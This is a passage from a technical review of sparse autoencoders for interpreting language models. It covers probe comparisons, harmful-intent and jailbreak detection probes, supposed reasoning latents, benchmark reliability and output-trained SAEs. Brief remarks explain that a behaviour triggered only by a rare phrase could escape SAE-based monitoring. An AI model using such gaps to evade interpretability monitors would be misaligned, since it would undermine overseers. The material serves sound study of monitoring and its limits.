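Most published comparisons skip the first step, so they don't show that the model uses the property. The property may be a concept that people care about but the model doesn't have. An SAE without a latent for it may then be an accurate description of the model.

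*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* reports that passing the property's direction itself through the SAE to see which latents activate gives misleading results. A direction isn't a typical activation, and it can have a negative component along a latent's direction, which an SAE can't represent because its latents are never negative. No version of the test can find a feature that nobody has thought to look for.

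### Probes on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on latents with probes on raw activations in 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had been on the front page or whether one sentence implied another. They used the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They tried five methods on the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

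They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. To avoid rewarding lucky results, they tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods and picked whichever did best on validation data. That person would have picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and their average test score would have been slightly lower than without SAE probes. SAE probes also didn't help on average when there were few training examples or one class was rare. When some examples were deliberately mislabeled, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression on the raw activations.

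This comparison can't show whether information was lost or scattered across latents. Increasing the dictionary size from 16,000 latents to a million made little difference. If the SAEs did badly because they had too few latents to represent the relevant features, larger ones should have done better, unless increased absorption canceled the gain. A higher L0 and more latents per probe both helped, which is consistent with properties being spread over many latents, some too weak to be active in a very sparse SAE.

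For eight of these tasks, the researchers also tested the probes on examples that differed systematically from the training examples, and the raw probes generally held up better. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't activate at all on the French phrase. The model may well represent the French phrase elsewhere, so the latent's failure as a detector doesn't prove that the SAE lost the concept. Removing latents that looked irrelevant recovered only a little of the drop in performance.

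A comment on the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objects to using one layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few features in some other layer, and choosing the wrong layer would hurt probes restricted to a few latents more than probes on the whole activation. This could explain some of the gap even if the SAE lost nothing.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole text.

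They also found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it exposed errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled for grammaticality. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the vote much more often than a logistic regression on the raw activations did. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones. Logistic regression could also find mislabeled sentences.

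### Harmful intent

In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to measuring loss directly, because they also trained probes on reconstructions. The probes detected harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking the model to help with something harmful. The researchers trained them at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply. Some harmless prompts only looked harmful, for instance because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The researchers tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, which included jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful in ways not covered by the training data.

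The scores in the last two rows below come from subtracting the reported drops from the raw probe's scores.

| Probe trained on | AUC, familiar kinds of prompt | AUC, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Gemma Scope reconstructions | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Reconstructions from an SAE trained further on chats | 0.998 | 0.960 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the raw probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 1,000. With the original SAE's reconstructions, this happens in about one pair in 20. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. However, the reconstructions might still contain that information in a form that the probe did not learn to use because it was not needed on the familiar prompts. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help to distinguish these explanations.

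No single latent separated even the training prompts well. Probes on 5 to 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe with only a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data.

Training the autoencoder further on chats closed about half the gap in probe performance between latents and raw activations, as one would expect if the original training data had too few chats for it to learn latents for chat-specific features. But adding the probe's own prompts to the chat data made no clear difference, even when they were repeated. The results were noisy, but rarity in the training data doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap.

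Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, or its latents may represent coincidental cues as well as real ones. They guess that a mixture of these is responsible. They also found the latents useful for cleaning their data. For example, they used one latent to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed such problems before the comparison, which helped the raw probes too, so the results somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

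These results also don't show that the model used the information the SAE lost. The researchers labeled a prompt harmful even if a jailbreak succeeded and the model complied, so the label doesn't always match the model's behavior. One could test whether the model uses this information by replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking whether it changes which requests it refuses.

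### Later comparisons

Probes on raw activations still outperformed probes on latents in a later study, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which tested how well probes predict when a model will decide to use a tool. In a preliminary comparison, they did better on every measure for both GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The paper still favours latents for monitoring because a person can inspect them. Classifiers that use latents can also learn shortcuts specific to their datasets, as classifiers of malicious prompts did in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026).

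Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that these failures come from poorly learned dictionaries, not from sparse coding itself. They also argue that linear probes can fail when features are in superposition. Ignoring constant factors, if a model has a million concepts with 100 active at a time, a nonlinear method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A linear probe trained on some combinations of concepts may therefore fail on new combinations, so even a probe on raw activations can miss information they contain, though this evidently didn't happen with harmful intent.

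In their synthetic tests, SAEs also failed on new combinations of features. Replacing the encoder with an iterative solver didn't help, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. With the true dictionary, the solver recovered the features almost perfectly. Choi and colleagues also found that an iterative solver didn't help when the dictionary was poorly learned.

On Pythia-70M, a dictionary learned with such a solver was the only unsupervised method whose probes beat those on raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, the solver beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. A better dictionary and encoder can therefore recover some of what SAE probes miss.

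### Tracing a behavior through the error

Probes show what is readable from the reconstruction. To see whether the model depends on the rest, researchers can treat the unreconstructed part of the activation as a component of the model in its own right, often called an error node. If m is some measure of behavior, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, the error node's influence is approximately

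$$\nabla_x m \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

where ∇ₓm is the sensitivity of m to each entry of the activation. An error with little variance can still have a large influence if it lies in a sensitive direction. The formula is only accurate for small errors. For larger ones, researchers can run the model with and without the error, as Engels and colleagues did when they added parts of it back and measured the average loss. Doing this for one behavior at a time would reveal a dependence that an average over all text hides.

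If an SAE's reconstruction error has a large influence on a behavior, the behavior depends on something the SAE didn't reconstruct. This could be a missing feature, a known feature at the wrong strength, or unstructured variation. To identify a missing feature, researchers would still have to find a direction in the error that corresponds to a property of the input.

### Supposed reasoning latents

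Ma and colleagues predict from their suppression theorem that an SAE may keep a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and lose the more varied activity that accompanies it. They also tested whether latents that seem to represent reasoning respond to such cues.

Researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, including Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained to reason. For each combination, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words or phrases that most activated each latent. This activated 45–90% of the selected latents, depending on the combination.

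That range includes latents that responded by as little as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations with the most detailed results, 23–66% of the latents responded strongly, by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted each latent's strongest response, which raises all of these figures.

They gave up to 20 of the remaining latents in each of those 14 combinations to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. It guessed what each latent detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. It had up to ten rounds to find three working examples of each kind. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

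This is good evidence against labeling a latent "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text. The zero is harder to interpret, because a determined search would probably find counterexamples for many useful detectors too. Running the same search on latents for simpler concepts would show how strict the test is.

In a small additional experiment, the team amplified three of the candidate latents in Gemma 3 12B. The model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%, though the abstract describes the effects as minimal. The lowest score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the edit probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

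None of this shows that the SAEs lost the model's reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant information could be spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly. One could test for loss by training a probe to distinguish valid reasoning steps from invalid ones that use the same wording, first on raw activations and then on SAE reconstructions.

### Latents that never respond to their feature

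The first section's toy experiment with 22 features comes from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit by Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, an independent researcher. Bal trained a small network to store 32 features in 8 dimensions. The network kept only the 22 most important. For each of the 22, Bal found the SAE latent with the most similar direction, set it to zero and measured the effect on the network's output.

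In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 features were matched to a latent that never activated, and only one of those 17 matches passed a standard test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The abstract describes the 17 as 77% of the features that passed, but 77% is their share of all 22. When Bal repeated the experiment with tighter control over randomness, 18 features passed, and 3 of those had a latent that never activated for them. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features had such a latent in each experiment, even though those matches were almost perfect.

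Superposition explains both failures in the well-trained SAE. In each case, the network had stored two features in opposite directions. Bal's matching ignored the sign, so it matched both features to the same latent, which activates for only one of them. The latent was therefore useless for monitoring the other feature, but it could still be used to edit it. Forcing the latent to a negative value controlled that feature, and in one case changed its output 310 times as much as the other features' outputs changed on average.

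The SAE may not have lost the second feature. A latent that is never negative can't reconstruct activations on the opposite side, so either another latent reconstructs them or the SAE reconstructs them badly. These cases can't be distinguished by a matching rule that ignores sign and keeps only the closest latent, but they could be by a rule that required the latent to point the same way as the feature.

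Bal also estimated directions for 83 concepts, from astronomy to beekeeping, and compared them with the latents in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never activated on its concept. This may not mean that the SAE missed the other concepts, because Bal estimated each direction from just 16 prompts. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the estimated directions may have shared something unrelated to the concepts.

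### Which scores to trust

Researchers usually use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, to check whether a new SAE design loses less. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of these tests and recommends against using two, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR trains a classifier on biased data and measures how much removing latents corrects the bias. TPP measures whether removing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class.

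When 500 latents were removed, SCR and TPP scores both got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Even with the usual 10 latents removed, TPP scores were essentially unrelated to how closely the dictionary matched the true features. Claims about better targeted edits deserve little weight if they rest on these scores.

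The most reliable test used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks. With probes on five latents, a difference of 0.008 in accuracy exceeded the noise from repeating the test on the same SAE. But similar designs were hard to rank with it. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 7 of 34 scores separated them reliably, and four of those measured reconstruction. On synthetic data, classification accuracy with 16 latents was near its ceiling, above 99%, for almost every SAE, although the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

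Even a reliable classification score may not measure how many of a model's features an SAE has learned. Chanin's audit used synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, where the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. Chanin assumed that the SAEs would learn roughly the most common quarter of the features and used the rest as a negative control, on which a good benchmark's scores should not track the SAE's quality. A benchmark can therefore pass the audit even if its scores don't improve when an SAE learns rarer features.

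### A test with matched features

We know too little about the features in real models to separate a feature's variance from its complexity and its role in the model's behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest testing SAE probes on toy models with known features, such as networks trained on board games. The networks studied by Lampinen and colleagues would suit this question even better, because their easy and hard features matter equally to the task but differ about tenfold in variance.

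In the experiment, researchers would train SAEs on the last hidden layer of such a network, with a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. For each SAE, they would splice the reconstructions into the network and measure the network's accuracy on the easy and hard outputs separately. They would also check whether any single latent tracks parity. If accuracy on the hard output stayed high but no latent tracked parity, the SAE would have spread the feature across several latents without losing it. This could easily happen, because the network computes parity through intermediate steps that might get their own latents.

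The earlier calculations predict that an SAE will keep the easy feature and lose parity, which is about a third as strong, over a roughly threefold range of penalties. Losing parity would add only about five percentage points to the FVU, but the network's accuracy on parity would fall to chance.

To test whether complexity matters apart from variance, the researchers could stretch the activations along the parity direction until both features had the same variance, and shrink the weights that read it by the same factor. The network's outputs would stay exactly the same. If the SAE then kept both features, low variance would have caused the loss. If it still lost parity, the cause would have to be something else about how the network represents complex features, such as the intermediate steps competing for latents. A similar pair of features, one present on half the inputs and one on a tenth,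 could be used to test rarity in the same way.

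## What changes when training measures the effect on the model's output?

A quiet feature has a better chance of getting a latent if training measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's output. In end-to-end training, researchers run the language model on the same text with and without the SAE's reconstructions in place of its activations. They adjust the SAE to make the two sets of predictions agree, and leave the language model's own weights unchanged. They usually measure the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

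$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

Here p_v is the probability that the unmodified model gives token v, and q_v is the probability with the reconstruction in place. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

### Weighting errors by sensitivity

For small errors, the KL divergence is itself a squared error, but with a different weight for each direction. Suppose the reconstruction differs from the activation by e. The model turns its final scores, called logits, into probabilities, and the Jacobian J contains the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation. The error therefore changes the logits by about Je. The divergence is lowest when the error is zero, so it has no linear term, and the first term that remains is quadratic:

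$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top J^\top F J\, e, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

F is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, which measures how strongly changes in the logits affect the probabilities. For example, adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so F gives that change no weight.

In an invented example, activations vary along two perpendicular directions whose errors don't interact. A direction's sensitivity is its diagonal entry in JᵀFJ.

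| Direction | Variance | Sensitivity | Squared error if the SAE omits it | KL divergence if the SAE omits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-variance | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Low-variance | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

An SAE with room for only one direction should keep the one with more variance to minimize squared error, but the one with more effect on the model's output to minimize KL divergence. Whitening and the weights from Cui and colleagues also change how much each direction counts, but they use only the variance and not the output.

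The earlier formula for the value of a latent changes accordingly. For a feature of strength a and sensitivity s on a fraction p of inputs, a latent now lowers the loss by

$$\frac{p\,s}{2}\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{s}\right)^2$$

if a is greater than λ/s. (With s = 2, this is the formula for squared error.) A sensitive feature therefore has a lower cutoff. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained, parity had about a third of the easy feature's strength. If the output layer makes up for this by responding three times as steeply to parity, parity's sensitivity is nine times as high. With λ = 0.4, strengths of 3 and 1, and sensitivities of 2 and 18, a latent for parity would lower the loss by about 10% more than one for the easy feature. Under squared error, it would lower the loss by less than a tenth as much.

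The approximation is local, meaning it is reliable only for small changes, and it can fail badly when the model is confident. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, and losing a feature makes them equally likely. The quadratic formula gives a divergence of 0.10, but the true value is 0.64. End-to-end training uses the true divergence, so it accounts for this effect. Methods that rely on gradients alone would underestimate it.

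### End-to-end SAEs on GPT-2

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three training losses on GPT-2 small. All of their SAEs had an L1 penalty and 46,080 latents, and trained on about 410 million tokens. The standard SAE minimized squared error, and the output-only SAE minimized KL divergence. A third SAE, here called the downstream SAE, also had to keep the activations in later layers close to their normal values:

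$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the normal activation at layer k, and â⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation there when the SAE's output replaces the activation at layer l. L is the number of layers, φ weights the penalty, and β weights the later-layer errors.

At layer 6, splicing in either output-trained SAE raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as splicing in a standard SAE with the same L0, for L0 values between 50 and 300 active latents. The researchers then picked three SAEs that raised the loss by similar amounts and studied them more closely.

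| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Splice cost (nats) | Average length of reconstruction, relative to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 92% |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 31% |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 56% |

(The last column leaves out the first token of each passage.) The gain was smaller at layer 10, where a standard SAE with an L0 of 75 had a splice cost of 0.202, compared with 0.131 for an output-only SAE with an L0 of 62 and 0.144 for a downstream SAE with an L0 of 70.

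End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training, but extra computation doesn't explain the gap, because giving the standard SAE twice as much text or two-thirds more latents made no noticeable difference. Braun and colleagues concluded that standard SAEs use some of their latents for features that matter less to the model. This is plausible, but the end-to-end SAEs were trained to minimize almost exactly the increase in the model's loss when their reconstructions replace its activations. A small increase is therefore weaker evidence for them than for an SAE that wasn't trained on it. Braun and colleagues respond to this objection that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and so should optimize for that directly.

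Training doesn't penalize the output-only SAE for errors in directions to which the output has zero sensitivity, so the SAE can put anything there. It reconstructed the activations poorly and left those in every later layer much further from normal than the standard SAE did. Part of the error was in scale. GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, so a reconstruction at a third of the normal length can still lead to a similar output, but whatever later layers add is then too large relative to the reconstruction.

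The output-only SAE also learned quite different latents with each random seed. Many dictionaries apparently produce nearly the same output, and some may do so through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A latent in such a dictionary would describe a way to get the right answer from GPT-2, but not necessarily how GPT-2 normally produces it.

Adding the later-layer errors to the loss fixed much of this. The downstream SAE learned similar latents across seeds, and its errors in the later layers were close to the standard SAE's. But the added terms are squared errors, so they bring back the bias toward high-variance features. If a feature also varies little in the later layers, only the KL term does much to preserve it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the added terms may encourage the SAE to learn less important features.

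### What the dictionaries contain

Braun and colleagues also plotted the decoder directions of the standard and downstream SAEs on a two-dimensional map and examined regions where directions from one SAE were much more common. One region at layer 10 contained 593 latents from the standard SAE and 2 from the downstream SAE. Most of these latents had no obvious theme, but all pointed partly away from the first principal component, the direction in which GPT-2's first token has an enormous value.

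The downstream SAE reconstructed this component accurately at the first token (correlation with the original of 0.996) but poorly at later tokens (0.262). To test whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the component at every later token with its value from a different text. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than the same replacement did for any of the next 29 principal components. At later tokens, the standard SAE was therefore accurately reconstructing variation that GPT-2 hardly uses. Bypass removes this direction manually, whereas output training led the SAE to drop it only where it had little effect on the output.

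This is good evidence that an output loss can remove a strong but unimportant signal. It is harder to find evidence on the map that it adds weak but important ones. In one region at layer 6, the downstream SAE had 48 latents and the standard SAE had 2. These latents were mostly for line breaks and the marker that separates documents. The marker's signal is hardly weak, since at layer 10 it has unusually large values along the first principal component. The standard SAE may also have represented the same information with fewer latents, or with latents elsewhere on the map.

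Output training also seems to have removed some distinctions. The standard SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by", "issued by" and "stop by", while the downstream SAE's latents for "by" and "from" covered a broader range of contexts. In two neighboring regions, the standard SAE had 75 latents and the downstream SAE had 22. Many of them were active at the end of a sentence and predicted how the next would start. One of the standard latents was active in baking recipes, where the next sentence is likely to begin with a word like "Then" or "Afterwards". If the downstream SAE has no equivalent, it may have dropped a useful but uncommon feature, or it may have represented the same prediction with a combination of more general latents.

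### How much of the gain comes from new features?

End-to-end training takes a lot of computation because every step requires running the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that collecting the activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much computation this way. The extra passes through the model account for a factor of four, running all the layers for a factor of two, and being unable to share stored activations between SAEs for a factor of six. He says this has kept the method from spreading. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains on reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty.

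Karvonen's alternative needs less compute. It trains on squared error as usual and adds a KL divergence loss on the model's output only for the last 25 million tokens. He recalculated the weight of the KL divergence for every batch so that it contributed as much to the loss as the squared error did. Splicing an autoencoder into the model raises the model's loss, and this final stage reduced that increase by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, the result was as good as or better than full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but worse with 20. With 160, ordinary training alone did about as well as end-to-end training. An output loss may matter most when few latents can be active, because there is then the least room to represent both strong signals and important ones.

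The speed of the improvement suggests that training mostly adjusted latents the SAE already had. Karvonen tested this by restricting how the SAE's weights could change. With a rank-2 adapter, which can shift the decoder directions only within a single shared plane, training still gave more than half of the full improvement. This restricted training can't have given thousands of missing features their own directions, although it might have restored one or two directions to which the output is very sensitive. Small corrections applied after the SAE gave roughly 60% of the improvement, and added little when Karvonen combined them with the fine-tuning. He concluded that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

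Replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions increases the model's loss, and this increase can be reduced without changing the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) instead trained small adapters in the language model, so that the model learned to work with the reconstructions. On the Gemma Scope SAEs, this reduced the loss increase by 30–55%, although the SAEs' features stayed the same. A similar reduction from training the SAE therefore does not prove that it has found new features. The adapted model also differs slightly from the model that the researchers set out to explain.

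SAEs that degrade the model's output by similar amounts when spliced in can have very different latents. Karvonen's fully end-to-end SAEs matched his fine-tuned ones on this measure but did worse on several SAEBench tests, including absorption and a test of whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others. (They also did worse on SCR and TPP, the two tests that Chanin advises against using.) He suspected this was because they were trained on consecutive tokens instead of shuffled ones. However, when he fine-tuned existing SAEs, raising the batch size from 2 passages to 32 made no significant difference.

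An output loss does not protect against absorption, because absorption can leave the reconstruction perfect and still lowers the sparsity penalty.

Karvonen acknowledges that end-to-end SAEs might score worse because they describe the model's computation more faithfully and that computation is hard to interpret. But when output-only SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, they can't all be the one faithful description. When he fine-tuned existing SAEs, ReLU SAEs improved at classifying text with a few latents and at editing facts about cities, while TopK SAEs changed less and in no consistent direction.

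### Choosing latents by gradient

Gradients show how sensitive the model's output is to changes in an activation, and a sparse autoencoder can use them in training without a change to its loss function. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson et al., 2024) found only a weak correlation in GPT-2 between the length of a random perturbation to an activation and the resulting change in the model's loss. Perturbations in different directions could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude. The gradient predicted the change in loss much better than length did, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

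Their gradient SAE, or g-SAE, is a TopK SAE that ranks latents by a different score. Where ordinary TopK compares the latents' values zᵢ, a g-SAE compares

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\lvert d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{model} \rvert\right)$$

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and the gradient is that of the language model's own prediction loss. If β times the gradient term is 4 for one latent and 0.1 for another, a value of 1 for the first gives a score of 5, while a value of 3 for the second gives a score of only 3.3. The weaker latent gets the place. This directly addresses the problem that a weak feature can't become active under TopK when k others are stronger.

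The training loss is still squared error, but the method changes which latents can reduce it. A latent gets a training signal only when it is active, so latents with more influence on the output get more training. On GPT-2 small, g-SAEs and TopK SAEs reconstructed activations about equally well, but the model's loss rose slightly less when g-SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. With 32 active latents, 34% of g-SAE latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. Olmo and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive for five batches, so these figures could include working latents for rare features.

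The clearest improvement was in steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activation to change the output. For each latent, the researchers listed the tokens that its direction favored most and measured how much steering raised their probability. On average, the increase was more than five times as large for g-SAEs as for TopK SAEs. The strongest latents had about the same effect in both, but g-SAEs had fewer latents with hardly any effect, which accounts for the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the influential g-SAE latents represent features that the TopK SAE had missed, because the researchers didn't match latents between the two dictionaries.

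*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients only after training, to rank the latents of an existing SAE. Its method, GradSAE, estimates a latent's influence on an answer by multiplying the latent's value by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that value. The researchers tested it with a Gemma Scope SAE for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, on reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly. Zeroing the ten latents with the highest estimated influence reduced the share of exact answers from 100% to 51%, compared with 92% after zeroing the ten with the highest values and 98% after zeroing ten of the active latents with the least estimated influence.

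How strongly a latent activates is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences the model's answer. But GradSAE can rank only the latents that the SAE has. A feature without a latent stays in the reconstruction error, so finding it would require applying the gradient to that error, as with the error nodes in the previous section.

A third method uses gradients to choose which layer's activation the SAE reconstructs. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single TopK SAE on activations from several layers of Llama 3.2 1B. For each token, the SAE reconstructed the layer activation that, according to the gradient, contributed most to the log-probability of the next token. With 64 active latents, replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowered the model's loss by 0.20, while using an ordinary TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues attribute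 the improvement to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't contribute to the prediction.

However, their main experiments use the actual next token to choose which layer to alter, even during evaluation. They point out that the activation depends only on earlier text, but the choice of layer still depends on the correct answer, which could account for some of the improvement. Choosing the layer from the model's own prediction would be a fairer test. A negative splice cost is also a strange goal for an explanation, because it means the model predicts text better with the SAE than without it, and so behaves differently from the original. That difference would count as an error under KL divergence.

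### Rare features under an output loss

An output loss depends on how much each feature affects the output, but training still averages it over ordinary text. A feature present on one input in a million therefore needs 10,000 times the effect of a feature present on one in a hundred to contribute equally to the average. If losing the common feature causes a KL divergence of 0.001 whenever it is present, losing the rare one would have to cause a divergence of 10. For a model that was almost certain of the next token, that means making the token about 22,000 times less likely.

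The table uses the invented features from the first section to show what improves and what doesn't. It adds a version of the allergy feature that is a thousand times rarer. The last column multiplies each feature's frequency by its importance, treating the rise in loss as if it were the KL divergence.

| Invented feature | Frequency | Variance | Average effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space used for layout | 10% | 9.0 | 0.001 |
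| Past tense | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Drug allergy | 0.1% | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Drug allergy, much rarer | 0.0001% | 0.000025 | 0.000003 |

The layout feature counts 360 times as much as the allergy feature by variance, but only a third as much by average effect. The rarer version again falls behind by a factor of more than 300, although losing it would be just as harmful to the patient concerned.

A feature this rare would also appear only about 410 times in Braun and colleagues' training data, and about 25 times in Karvonen's fine-tuning stage. If the training text never triggers a behavior, the features specific to that behavior have no effect on the loss. For example, a model might behave a certain way only in response to a particular phrase. If the training text doesn't contain that phrase, an SAE could lose the feature that detects it and still have a KL divergence of zero on that text.

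Using larger dictionaries to find rare features takes a lot of compute. The forum post *domain specific saes* cites Anthropic's estimate that finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion latents in use. An output loss could give an unusually influential feature higher priority, but most rare features would still have low priority. The post recommends training the SAE on text from a domain of interest. Researchers could combine this with an output loss, so that a rare, weak feature would appear more often in the training data and be weighted by its influence, but they would have to know in advance which kind of text to choose.

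Training on the output can also miss redundant features. Suppose a model answers correctly if either of two features is present, and both are usually present together. Losing one barely changes the output, and the gradient with respect to each may be close to zero. An output loss then rewards keeping one of the two, but does little to favor either one or to preserve both. If one is in a part of the model that the SAE doesn't replace, the loss may not reward keeping the other at all, even though the model normally uses it. Olmo and colleagues mention a related risk for their method. If activations sit on plateaus where small changes have little effect, the gradient may not indicate how the output would respond to a larger change.

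### Has output training recovered a quiet feature?

None of these experiments started with a known quiet feature, showed that the model uses it, and then found it in an output-trained SAE but not in a comparable standard one. Braun and colleagues came closest, finding that some of the downstream SAE's latents pointed in directions very different from any in the standard dictionary. Those latents could include features that the standard SAE missed, but the researchers didn't measure their variance or test their influence individually. Olmo and colleagues did test influence, but for random samples of latents rather than features known to be missing from another SAE.

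The experiment proposed in the previous section, on a network with one easy feature and one parity feature, could also compare standard and output-trained SAEs. As the sparsity penalty rises, a standard SAE should lose parity first. With the strengths and sensitivities assumed earlier, an output-trained SAE should lose the easy feature first and keep parity until the penalty is about three times as high.

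Correct answers from the spliced network alone wouldn't confirm this, because the SAE's nonlinear encoder might compute parity from the intermediate steps and write the answer in a form that the output layer can read. The researchers would also need to find a latent that tracks parity, change the original activation along that latent's direction, and check that the network's answer about parity changes while its answer about the easy feature stays the same.
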